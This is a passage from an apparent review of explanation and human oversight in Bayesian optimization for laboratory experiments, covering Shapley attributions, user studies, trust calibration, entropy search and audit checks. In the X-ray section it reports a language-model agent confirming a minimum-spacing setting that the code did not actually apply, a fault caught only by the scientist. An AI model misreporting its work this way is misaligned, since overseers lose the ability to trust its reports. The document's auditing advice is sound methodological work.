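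A second chart shows accuracy over the 40 rounds. Accuracy stayed fairly steady with explanations and fluctuated widely without them, particularly in later rounds. The two candidates get closer together as the expert's input gets less weight, and Adachi and colleagues think the Shapley values helped the researchers see small differences. But choosing the worse of two nearly identical candidates makes little difference, so the larger benefit would have to come from the early rounds, where the candidates are far apart.

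The explanations added hardly any time, since the researchers' own deliberation took up most of each round.

Two participants used the system in opposite ways. One relied heavily on the optimizer's suggestions at first, which Adachi and colleagues identify as automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it. They write that explanations and accuracy feedback can reduce this bias, but they do not report how much this participant's choices changed. Each choice also trains the system's preference score, so when an expert agrees with the optimizer without forming her own view, the system records the optimizer's judgement as hers.

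The other participant kept trusting their own preferences even after the surrogate had improved. In this case, Adachi and colleagues rely on the guarantee to bring the search back to the optimum. The guarantee works by gradually reducing the influence of the participant's choices, and this would have happened even if the participant had been right.

Some of the researchers expected to learn how the electrolyte works from the surrogate and its explanations. Adachi and colleagues warn against this, because the surrogate is fitted to only a few dozen data points. A researcher who treats a Shapley value as a fact about the chemistry may revise her own knowledge to match something less reliable.

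### A numerical rule for overruling

In the ShapleyBO papers, the software makes one proposal, and a rule determines whether the human replaces it. Rodemann and colleagues tested this on a soft exosuit, a wearable device that supports the back during lifting. Its two settings control how much it helps with lifting and with lowering, and the best combination differs from person to person.

The data came from 15 healthy people who had lifted a 2 kg load with different settings and said which of two settings they preferred. Rodemann and colleagues estimated a preference curve for each person and simulated everything else. A second optimizer stood in for the human who could overrule the main optimizer. It started with 90 data points, compared with 3 for the main optimizer.

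The simulated human accepts a proposal if the two settings contribute to its predicted result in roughly the expected proportion:

$$\frac{1}{c}<\frac{\phi_{\text{lift}}(\mu)\,/\,\phi_{\text{lower}}(\mu)}{\bar r}<c$$

The numerator is the ratio of the two Shapley values for the proposal's predicted mean. The denominator is the average of the same ratio over the human's own choices. With *c* = 2, the value used in the tests, the proposal's ratio must be between half and twice the human's average. Otherwise the human's choice replaces the proposal.

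The rule uses only the mean parts of the attributions. Rodemann and colleagues left out the uncertainty parts deliberately, to isolate what the model has learned about the importance of each setting. The rule therefore tests whether the human and the model agree about what produces a good result, and it ignores whether the experiment would provide information. Here are four invented proposals for a human whose average ratio is 3, where lower scores are better:

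| Proposal | Mean parts (lifting, lowering) | Uncertainty parts | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12, −4 | −1, −1 | 3 | Accept |
| 2 | −12, −4 | −40, −40 | 3 | Accept |
| 3 | +12, +4 | −40, −40 | 3 | Accept |
| 4 | −12, −1.5 | −1, −1 | 8 | Overrule |

Proposals 1 and 2 get the same decision, although one exploits and the other mainly explores. Proposal 3 also passes, even though both settings make its predicted result worse than average. It may be a good exploratory experiment, but it passes only because the two plus signs cancel in the ratio. Leaving out uncertainty matters in this simulation because the optimizer's score gave one unit of uncertainty 20 times the weight of one unit of predicted result.

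Rodemann and colleagues compared this team with four alternatives: the optimizer alone, the simulated human alone, a team in which the human overruled every second proposal, and a team that compared the settings themselves instead of their Shapley values. They ran 40 repetitions of 10 rounds for each of the 15 people. The team that used Shapley values had the best average result for all 15 people, and its advantage was significant at the 95% level for 10 of them. Its lead over the team that compared settings suggests that the Shapley values provided useful information beyond the settings themselves.

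The results barely changed with other values of *c*, or when a decision tree learned the rule from earlier runs, but they did depend on how much the human knew. In the supplement to the 2024 preprint, Rodemann and colleagues report that when they drastically cut the human's initial data, the optimizer alone beat all three teams, including the one with Shapley values. They conclude that the human needs some advantage in knowledge for the collaboration to work. An explanation could show this less informed human where the two models disagreed, but not which was right.

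No one read Shapley values in this study, and Rodemann and colleagues leave a trial with real users to future work. Most users also couldn't apply the rule as written, because they couldn't state the average ratio of their own Shapley values. They would need a chart showing the ratio for the proposal so they could judge whether it looked plausible.

### Choosing when there are several objectives

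A chemist often wants high yield, high purity, low cost and little waste, but may not know in advance how much of one she would give up for another. Preferential Bayesian optimization learns how she values these outcomes by having her choose between pairs of them. Shapley values for a single score don't show how the objectives trade off, which she has to judge.

*Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) proposes a method called MOLONE for choosing between two candidates. It samples settings in a small region around each candidate and measures how strongly each parameter affects the predicted outcomes there. It also measures how strongly each outcome affects the user's estimated preference. The user then sees a table with the columns "Why?" and "Why not?". If purity has a stronger effect near candidate A than near B, it appears as a reason for A and against B. The table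 doesn't recommend a candidate, because Chakraborty and colleagues want the user to weigh the reasons herself.

However, an outcome can have a strong effect on the user's preference without having a good value. The preference may be sensitive to purity near A because the purity there is barely acceptable, and the table would still list purity as a reason to prefer A. Half of the table is also repetition, because with only two candidates every reason for one is a reason against the other. Adding the predicted yield, purity, cost and waste of both candidates would be useful.

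Five AI researchers tried the method on an artificial problem with five inputs and four outputs. They had to maximize the sum of the first three outputs. Each made ten choices without explanations and then ten with them. The average utility was 1.69 without explanations and 1.83 with them. A simulated user who never made a mistake also averaged 1.83.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved the decisions, but everyone first did the task without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain. They also analyzed the two conditions as separate groups, although the same five people did both. The participants saw the outputs and knew which three counted, so they could have found the better option by adding three numbers. The problem had no real-world meaning, and no participant had expertise that could have justified overruling the model.

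### Letting the expert set the balance

A confidence bound needs a value for β before it can rank A and B. *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) describes software that leaves the choice between them to the expert. It plots predicted result against model uncertainty and shows each candidate unless another has both a better prediction and greater uncertainty. A and B would both appear, since A has the better prediction and B the greater uncertainty. A candidate with μ = 70 and σ = 5 would also appear, although the confidence bound would not propose it at any β while A and B are available. The expert might still want it for a practical reason, such as a cheaper catalyst.

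Stricker and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated two-week cell culture with eight adjustable settings. The aim is a high titer (product concentration) with a purity above 80%. The plots also show the probability of meeting the purity requirement and how well each recipe would tolerate small errors in its settings. In the first round, the expert accepts a 60% chance of sufficient purity, requires a predicted titer of at least 1,000 mg/L, and picks the five most uncertain recipes that remain. After six rounds, the expert requires a 90% chance and discards recipes with an uncertainty below 100 mg/L, because experimental variation is about that large. Only three recipes are left, so the expert runs three experiments instead of five.

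This display explains the choice by showing the expert what she gives up when she picks one candidate over another, which attributions don't show. Shapley values would complement it by showing which settings are responsible for a prediction.

Stricker and colleagues tested how much the expert matters by simulating four extreme types of expert over 30 rounds, with five different sets of starting data. One always chose the most uncertain recipe on offer, and another chose the one with the best prediction. The other two knew the true results, and one chose the best recipe and the other the worst. Choosing the best recipe gave the best results, followed by choosing the best prediction. Choosing the most uncertain recipe or the worst one gave poor results.

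The saboteur's model had nevertheless identified recipes about as good as the perfect expert's, with similar uncertainty, but the saboteur had never run them. Bad choices from a reasonable list can still improve the model a lot. A laboratory that doubts its past decisions should therefore test the recipe the final model predicts is best before settling for the best one already measured. Stricker and colleagues have not tested the system with real experts, and they note that it is not designed to beat ordinary Bayesian optimization.

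### When to overrule

Experts seem to help most at the beginning of a campaign. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), engineers and algorithms competed to develop a simulated chip-making process, and the engineers excelled in the early stages. According to *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), experts often change only one or two variables at a time, which may slow progress later and could explain why their advantage does not last.

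Experts can also stop searching too soon. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* describes a game in which 50 expert chemists and the optimizer EDBO searched for the best conditions for a reaction. EDBO found them in all 50 attempts, but many chemists stopped before reaching full yield because they thought they had already found the best conditions.

The expert's knowledge also has to be accurate. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026), an expert selects variables and the optimizer searches only those. On a test problem with 200 variables, this helped only if the expert found most of the important variables and included few irrelevant ones. With a weak expert, the optimizer could do worse than random search.

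A chemist deciding whether to test candidate B should therefore consider what information she has that the model lacks. The model already predicts a poor yield for B, so expecting a poor yield is a reason to reject it only if she expects an even lower yield than predicted.

She can test other objections by stating them as changes to the model. With β = 2, B leads A by 86 to 84:

| What the chemist knows | What to change | Result |
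|---|---|---|
| These settings are unsafe or impossible | Exclude them | B drops out |
| A similar reaction gave 60%, give or take 5 points | Add it as a less precise measurement | B falls to about 70, and A wins |
| A leak spoiled a measurement near B | Remove the measurement and refit | Both scores need recalculating |
| The project can't afford a risky experiment now | Lower β to 1 | A wins by 81 to 76 |
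| B looks wrong, but she can't say why | Nothing | B still leads by 2 points |

In the last case, she could reasonably choose either option. A gap of 2 points is small compared with an uncertainty of 10, so by the model's estimate she would lose little by choosing A. If B led by 20 points, a vague doubt would be a poor reason to overrule it, and she would do better to look for the source of the doubt first.

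Changing the model also prevents the same disagreement from coming up again. If she runs A instead, that gives the surrogate no information about B, so its uncertainty there stays at about 10 and the software will probably propose B again in the next round.

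## Testing whether explanations help the people who get them

The battery experiments involved four researchers, too few to show whether explanations help people in general. For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues recruited 213 people online to cook soft-boiled eggs on a simulated machine. The team chose this task because almost anyone can understand the goal, whereas people who tune industrial equipment are hard to recruit.

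### Cooking eggs with an optimizer

The machine has six settings: the egg's mass, its thermal properties, the ratio of yolk to white, the egg's starting temperature, the temperature at the edge of the yolk, and the altitude. A formula turns these into a cooking time, and the egg counts as perfect if that time is between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds. A real cook could not change most of these, but letting participants adjust them created a tuning problem with several parameters.

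Every participant practised on a chicken egg, then cooked three eggs without an explanation and three different eggs with one. For each egg, the optimizer recommended slightly wrong settings, and participants could adjust four or five of them. They had up to five attempts and learned after each one whether the egg was undercooked, slightly undercooked, perfect, slightly overcooked, or overcooked.

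The explanations came from TNTRules and listed which settings to tune and which to leave alone. One group of 71 people saw them as a bar chart and another as rules. The third group read sentences that the language model GPT-4 wrote from the rules.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 | 344 of 639 |
| "I understood the recommendations" (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
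| "I understood how the machine works" (1–5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
| Trust questionnaire, total score | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort (0–100) | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Overall workload (0–100) | 44.8 | 44.1 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in overall workload. Participants also needed fewer attempts to get a perfect egg.

The paper also reports that participants succeeded with an average of 32% of their eggs without explanations and 59% with them. Since everyone cooked three eggs in each half, these averages should equal the overall rates from the counts, 29% and 54%. One pair of figures must be wrong, although the improvement is about 25 points either way.

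The workload result may understate the benefit. Overall workload is the average of six ratings, including participants' rating of their own performance. That rating rose from 37.4 to 54.4, which Chakraborty and colleagues interpret as better performance. But the published averages are correct only if a higher rating was counted as more workload. If the rating were reversed in both conditions, overall workload would fall from 49.0 to 42.6.

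The study found no significant differences between the three formats, but its groups were too small to support the claim in the paper's title that format does not matter. Success rates varied so much between people that the difference between two groups of 71 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Still, any difference between formats was probably smaller than the difference between the two halves of the experiment.

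### Practice and hints

As in the MOLONE test, participants always did the half without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Before seeing an explanation, they had cooked four eggs and received feedback on up to 15 scored attempts. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that participants couldn't reuse what they had learned because each egg had its own settings and nobody cooked the same egg twice.

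According to the formula, the recommended settings cook the ostrich egg for 537 seconds, almost twice the target. Lowering only the yolk-to-white ratio, from 0.8 to 0.66, gives 269 seconds, which is perfect. For the duck egg, raising the same ratio from 0.7 to 0.75 is enough. A participant who learned to move one slider up or down according to the feedback could use that method on later eggs, with or without an explanation. A control group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much people improve through practice alone.

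The explanations also revealed much of the answer. For the ostrich egg, the text version advised a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.6–0.7, a starting temperature of 32–34 °C and a yolk temperature of 61–62 °C. Together these ranges cover about 1/3,000 of the combinations the three sliders allow. Chakraborty and colleagues made sure that the midpoints were not the solution, and the formula gives an undercooked egg there, but the upper ends of all three ranges give a perfect one. People who are given these ranges will do better whether or not they understand why the settings work.

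This result is still useful for an engineer who has to adjust an optimizer's final settings. It is less informative about a chemist deciding whether to run an exploratory experiment, because nobody can give her a range known to contain the right answer.

### Four things an explanation might improve

An explanation can improve someone's results without improving her understanding, and it can increase her trust without doing either. Reinhard, Li and Peters (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments and separated what people perceive, such as understanding and trust, from what they do and what happens as a result. For an optimizer, it helps to distinguish four outcomes:

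| Outcome | How to test it | In the egg study |
|---|---|---|
| Better results | Compare results with and without explanations | Improved, partly through hints and perhaps practice |
| Understanding | Ask people to predict what the optimizer will propose next, or what would change its choice | Participants rated their own |
| Trust | Use a questionnaire | Rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation |
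| Calibrated trust (trust that varies with the adviser's quality) | Compare how people treat good and bad proposals | Not tested, since no optimizer was faulty |

Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have felt they understood the system because they were succeeding. Participants' reported understanding improved on the two questions written for the study but not on the standard trust questionnaire, where the average for questions about whether the system was understandable and predictable stayed at 3.3 out of 5.

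Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do with advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People can trust a system highly and still rely on it badly, so trust questionnaires cannot show whether their reliance is appropriate.

Chakraborty and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance. As support, they note that among the successful results, 55.7% of participants had stayed within the suggested ranges and 44.3% had also tried other values. But all the explanations were accurate, so staying within the ranges was never a mistake. A test for over-reliance needs to include some misleading explanations.

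### Do explanations make people accept bad advice?

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. A language model advised them and was right 75% of the time, so the experiment included both good and bad advice. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photos and on the technical data, or both.

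To tell whether people got better at recognizing bad advice, one has to look at good and bad advice together. Signal detection theory, developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, combines the two rates into a sensitivity, d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, gives the formula as

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

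Here *H* is the hit rate, *FA* is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the car experiment, a hit means following correct advice and a false alarm means following wrong advice. A d′ of 0 means that people follow both equally often. The published rates give these values:

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions | d′ |
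|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

Explanations improved decisions mainly because people followed the advice more often. Always following it would have given 75% correct decisions, more than any group achieved. Sensitivity was low in all four groups and hardly changed. The figures for wrong advice are less certain than the others because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts. The increase in following wrong advice due to explanations alone was not statistically significant.

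Showing the separate verdicts was more clearly harmful. When the photo-based and data-based verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement between the verdicts did not indicate whether the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so they could share the same errors. A chemist faces a similar problem when a Shapley chart, a rule and a map all favour one experiment but all describe the same surrogate.

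People can also rely on advice too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 judgements, some by dermatologists and other medical specialists. People kept a correct answer 80% of the time when the advice contradicted it, but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice only 34% of the time. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, so people were again poor at telling good advice from bad, though here their main mistake was to ignore good advice.

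Four of the data sets also included explanations, in 16 versions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in sensitivity or in the general tendency to accept advice. Explanations did not make the dermatologists more accurate than advice alone did. A better method was to have a person and the AI judge each case independently and to ask a second person when they disagreed. This beat ordinary advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. An optimization team could borrow the idea by having the chemist write down her choice before seeing the proposal.

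Pooled results also suggest a small benefit. Haag (2026) combined studies with a total of 7,706 participants to compare AI advice with and without explanations in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. The improvement was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, which is consistent with the egg study's result for formats.

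The improvement in the egg study was about 0.9 standard deviations, ten times the average in Haag's meta-analysis. The comparison is rough because the meta-analysis covers classification tasks, not tuning settings. Still, the gap would be easier to explain if much of the benefit came from the hints and from practice.

Experts could react differently from the participants in most of this research. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. A process chemist's knowledge could help her recognize a bad proposal, but she may also be more confident in an explanation that matches what she already believes.

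### Replacing the selector in secret

The most direct test of calibrated trust would be to replace the selector in some campaigns and ask experts to identify those campaigns. No such test seems to have been published for Bayesian optimization, and the closest experiments involve image classifiers.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed 200 people models for recognizing dog breeds (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). Some models were defective because they had been trained to rely on an irrelevant signal in the picture. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Those who did not know what the defect might be gave the defective models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more hesitant but not enough to reject the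 models. Among those who knew about the possible signals, only one group, which saw one of the three kinds of explanation, gave a median rating below 3.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment. Users rated normal models adequately, but they did not convincingly reject a model that relied on an irrelevant background, though they did reject models with other kinds of bug. These results matter for optimizers because a faulty selector can also produce sensible-looking proposals for the wrong reason.

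A test for optimizers could work like this:

1. Use a reaction for which chemists have already measured every condition, such as the 1,728 reactions in the CIME4R case study. Simulated campaigns then need no new experiments.
2. Tell the experts which selector the software is supposed to use, for example μ + 2σ, and that some campaigns use a different one.
3. Replace the selector in half of the campaigns. One replacement could ignore uncertainty, and another could add a hidden bonus for a particular supplier's ligands.
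4. Show each expert a series of campaigns in random order, some with explanations and some with only the settings, μ and σ.
5. After each campaign, ask whether the selector was the stated one and whether the expert would run the next proposal.

The second question in the last step measures reliance. If experts accept proposals from genuine and replaced selectors equally often, their trust is not calibrated, even if it is high.

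The replaced selectors need to find yields about as good as the genuine one does, or experts could spot them from the poor results without reading any explanations. Half of the experts should know what kinds of replacement to expect, since the image experiments suggest that this can affect what people find.

The most important decision is how to explain a replaced selector. If the software explains the score that actually chose the experiment, the hidden bonus will appear somewhere in the attribution, and the test shows whether experts notice it. If the software still explains μ + 2σ, it describes a formula that is no longer in use, and experts could detect the replacement only by noticing that the proposed experiment does not have the highest μ + 2σ score. Both situations could occur in practice, so the study should report their results separately.

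### A made-up result

Suppose 20 experts each judge ten campaigns with explanations, so that there are 100 judgements of replaced selectors and 100 of genuine ones. They flag 70 of the replaced selectors and, by mistake, 40 of the genuine ones. A hit now means flagging a replaced selector, and the sensitivity is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.70) - \Phi^{-1}(0.40) = 0.52 + 0.25 \approx 0.78$$

Suppose that without explanations the same experts flag 50% of the replaced selectors and 22% of the genuine ones. Their sensitivity is then 0.77, practically the same as with explanations. The rise in the detection rate from 50% to 70% would, on its own, wrongly suggest that explanations helped a lot. The explanations made the experts more suspicious of every selector but no better at telling replaced selectors from genuine ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that evaluations based on accuracy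 and agreement with the AI can miss such a shift in the threshold for accepting evidence.

If an expert flags all five of her replaced selectors, her hit rate is 100% and the formula for d′ gives infinity. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, which gives a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

The test would also have to be large. With 100 judgements of each kind, the 95% margin of error for d′ is about ±0.36, even if every judgement is independent. Detecting an improvement of 0.3 with 80% probability would take almost 600 judgements of each kind with explanations and as many without. With 20 experts, that is about 120 short campaigns each, too many for a single session.

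Half of the selectors in the experiment are replacements, but faulty selectors should be much rarer in a working laboratory. Suppose one in 50 is faulty and the experts perform as they did in the experiment. Among 1,000 selectors:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Working | 392 | 588 | 980 |
| Total | 406 | 594 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 406 alarms, or about 3%, are right. In the experiment, 64% of alarms were right, although the experts were equally good at the task. A selector that passes the inspection has a 1% chance of being faulty, compared with 2% before, so the experts' approval is only modest reassurance.

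For half of their alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the experts could flag only about 1.4% of the working selectors, which would require a d′ of about 2.7. Twelve experts, each with a d′ of 0.78, could in theory reach this by combining their judgements, because sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of independent judges. But experts who look at the same chart are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

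A low share of correct alarms can still be acceptable if false alarms take little time to check. Suppose checking a selector's code takes one hour and finds any fault, while an undetected fault wastes 100 hours of laboratory work. Checking the 406 flagged selectors would take 406 hours and save 1,400, for a net gain of 994. Checking all 1,000 without asking the experts would take 1,000 hours and save 2,000, for a net gain of 1,000. In this example, the laboratory would save slightly more time by checking every selector, even before counting the time the experts spend reading explanations.

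## Checking whether a fixed selection rule seeks information

Checking a selector's code can confirm that the software computes μ + βσ, but not how much the chemist will learn from the experiments this formula selects. To find that out, she has to calculate what she could learn from each experiment and compare it with the alternatives.

### What one measurement can tell

Suppose the model's belief about the true yield at a setting has a standard deviation of σ, and repeats of the experiment there scatter with a standard deviation of *s*. One measurement reduces the variance of the belief from σ² to σ²*s*²/(σ² + *s*²). Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a normal distribution with variance *v* is ½ ln(2πe*v*). The information gain is the entropy before the measurement minus the entropy after it:

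$$\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right)$$

The unit is the nat, and 0.69 nats make one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For a Gaussian process, the information gained about the function's value at the measured setting is also the information gained about the whole function, because the result depends on the function only through that value. The formula includes neither the predicted yield nor the eventual result, so the chemist can calculate the gain before she runs anything.

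Take three made-up candidates, with μ, σ and *s* in percentage points:

| Candidate | μ | σ | *s* | Information gain | Score, β = 2 | Score, β = 3 | Score, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 2 | 0.35 | 84 | 86 | 92 |
| B | 70 | 6 | 2 | 1.15 | 82 | 88 | 106 |
| C | 60 | 8 | 8 | 0.35 | 76 | 84 | 108 |

The rule μ + βσ picks A at β = 2, B at β = 3 and C at β = 6. A run of B would teach the chemist more than a run of C, even though C looks like the most exploratory choice at β = 6, where uncertainty adds 48 points to its score and only 36 to B's. Repeats at C scatter so widely that one measurement would only reduce σ from 8 to 5.7, whereas one at B would reduce it from 6 to 1.9. The chemist would have to run C nine times to learn as much as from one run of B.

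A large uncertainty share therefore does not prove that the rule seeks information. The confidence bound contains σ but not *s*, so it can give two settings the same score even when an experiment would reduce uncertainty much more at one than at the other. This problem disappears if the noise is the same everywhere, because the candidate with the largest σ then also has the largest information gain.

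### Information about what?

A chemist who only wants the best conditions gains little from knowing precisely how bad ones perform. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, has μ = 30, σ = 10 and *s* = 2. Its information gain is 1.63 nats, the highest of the four, but the chance that its true yield beats A's is about one in two million, so measuring D would tell her almost nothing about which conditions are best.

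Entropy search seeks information about the best setting instead. Hennig and Schuler (2011), in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, introduced it with the complaint that existing methods try to collect good values and not to learn about the optimum. It works like this:

1. From the surrogate, calculate for each setting the probability that it is the best one.
2. Calculate the entropy of these probabilities. It is high if many settings could be the best and zero if one certainly is.
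3. For each candidate experiment, go through the results it might give, update the surrogate for each, and recalculate the entropy.
4. Propose the experiment with the largest expected drop.

None of this has an exact solution for a Gaussian process over a continuous range. Hennig and Schuler replace the range with a finite set of representative points, approximate the probabilities, and look only one experiment ahead. *Predictive Entropy Search for Efficient Global Optimization of Black-box Functions* (2014) makes the calculation easier by turning it round. The information that a result *y* gives about the best setting *x*\* equals the information that knowing *x*\* would give about *y*, so the score can be written as

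$$H[y\mid \text{data},x]-\mathbb{E}_{x^*}\,H[y\mid \text{data},x,x^*]$$

The first term is the entropy of the predicted result at *x*. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the chemist knew where the optimum was.

Suppose A, B, C and D are the only settings and their yields are independent. Then A has a 94% chance of being the best, B about 6%, and C less than 1%. Measuring B would give about 0.13 nats of information about which setting is best, and measuring any of the others would give less than 0.02, so entropy search would propose B.

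A related rule, max-value entropy search, selects the experiment expected to give the most information about the value of the best yield, rather than about which setting produces it. It would propose A, because A is almost certainly the best setting. Measuring A's yield more precisely gives about 0.3 nats of information about the best yield, while measuring B gives less than 0.1. So D, B and A are each the most informative experiment, depending on what the chemist wants to know.

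She may want to know something else entirely. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) mapped films of nanoparticles with an X-ray beam. In one session they wanted to find the edge of a region, so they used a score that favours uncertain positions where the predicted mean changes most. That score would look poor if it were judged by the information it gives about the brightest spot.

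### Information as a means

Most optimization rules are designed to find good results, and information matters only because it helps find them. Hennig and Schuler distinguish two versions of the problem. In one, only the final answer counts, so a terrible yield doesn't matter if it helps locate the optimum. In the other, which they call the bandit setting, every result counts toward a total that should be good. The guarantee that Srinivas and colleagues proved for the confidence bound applies to the bandit setting, where an experiment at D would count as a loss however much we learned from it.

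Expected improvement accounts for information even less directly. It is calculated as if only one experiment remained, so it leaves out the value of anything the chemist could do with the knowledge afterwards.

Yu and colleagues make the same distinction between Bayesian experimental design, which chooses experiments to maximize information gain, and Bayesian optimization, which chooses them to reach a goal. But their tutorial also describes the acquisition function as identifying the most informative observation. That is true of entropy search but not of the confidence bound, and a chemist who took the description literally would misunderstand why the software proposed C.

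### Is expected improvement a form of entropy search?

Cheng, Papenmeier and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Framework for Entropy Search and Expected Improvement in Bayesian Optimization* that expected improvement can be derived as an approximation to max-value entropy search. This blurs the distinction between selection rules that seek information and those that don't.

Let *y*\* be the highest yield the reaction can give. Max-value entropy search requires the distribution of *y*\* after each possible measurement, which is hard to calculate. If we substitute a simpler distribution *q*, the average of ln *q*(*y*\*), plus a constant, is never larger than the true information gain. A common approximation is to maximize this lower bound instead of the information gain itself.

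Cheng and colleagues first choose an exponential distribution for *q*. It starts at the best yield known after the measurement, max(*y*, *f*\*), and falls off at a rate λ. The average becomes

$$\ln\lambda-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[y^*]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(y(x),f^*)]$$

Only the last term depends on the candidate *x*, and it equals λ times the expected improvement plus a constant. So for any positive λ, the candidate with the highest expected improvement maximizes the bound.

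The example fits this result. If the best measured yield is 79%, the expected improvements of A, B and C are 1.40, 0.18 and 0.02. Expected improvement therefore picks A, as does max-value entropy search, while the original form of entropy search picks B. The derivation concerns how high the best yield is, so it gives no reason to describe expected improvement as a way to locate the best setting, let alone to learn the whole function.

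The approximation is also rough. An exponential distribution is highest at its starting point, but in the example that Cheng and colleagues plot, the real distribution of *y*\* rises to a peak first. Maximizing a loose lower bound can lead to a different experiment than maximizing the information gain. The two rules also behaved differently in their benchmarks, where max-value entropy search did best on a 60-parameter path-planning problem but fell behind expected improvement on a 124-parameter car-design problem.

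A statistical test on six problems compared the values obtained by the exponential version and by expected improvement, and found no significant difference in 92.6% to 99.8% of iterations. With only ten runs of each rule, the test could detect only large differences. It also compared expected improvement only with the exponential version from its own derivation, not with the full entropy rule.

For a laboratory, the most serious restriction is that the proof assumes noiseless measurements. The problem with C comes from its noise, so the derivation does not apply to it.

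Cheng and colleagues then replace the exponential with a gamma distribution, which fits better and performs well in their tests. The resulting score has several terms that depend on the candidate, and the researchers leave its interpretation open, suggesting only that one term may push the choice away from what expected improvement would recommend. A score derived from an explicit information goal can therefore still be hard to explain to the person running the experiment.

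### First check: recompute the proposal

The formula alone doesn't settle whether a proposal is informative, so the chemist has to check the proposal itself, starting with whether the stated rule produced it. Suppose β is set to 3 in the software and the laboratory has just run C. With β = 3, the scores for A, B and C are 86, 88 and 84, so the rule would have proposed B. Either β was different or something other than the score determined the choice, and there is no point in explaining C's score until she knows which.

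The recomputation has to use the data and settings from that moment. In the X-ray experiments, one scientist directed a team of language-model agents that wrote the control code, while an established Gaussian-process package chose the positions to measure. During the first session, the scientist and agents changed the noise model, the search region and the number of objectives, and switched from expected improvement to a confidence bound that favoured exploitation. The scientist requested 23 such changes over three sessions, and a typical change affected the measurements about 22 minutes after the request. A log that listed only one acquisition function per campaign would have been wrong much of the time.

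Recomputing also catches settings that have no effect, which reading the settings would not reveal. In the third session, the minimum distance between positions was supposed to be 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed this value. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the code.

Many systems offer to "replay" a past run, but a replay may only reuse logged outputs. *R-LAM* (2026), a framework for automating scientific workflows, reconstructs a run this way. If the log contains "propose C", the replay will propose C again, regardless of what the formula would give. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) comes closer to what the chemist needs. Each iteration saves the script that fits the surrogate, its list of features, and its results, so anyone can return to an earlier version,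 rerun the script, and compare the regenerated model byte for byte.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a log can record settings that contradict the stated account, but that the contradiction is noticed only when an auditor compares the two. The planning software could make this comparison automatically after each proposal, since it only has to refit the surrogate and search for the highest score again.

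A match supports only the claim that μ + 6σ selected C. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) recommends stating next to each such claim the stronger one that the evidence does not support. Here, the stronger claim is that C was an informative experiment. Testing that claim requires the next check.

### Second check: compare with the best available

C's information gain of 0.35 nats means little without a comparison. It is 30% of the best gain available among A, B and C, which is 1.15 nats. Picking one of the three at random would give 0.62 nats on average, so if the software proposed C to gain information about the reaction, it did worse than chance.

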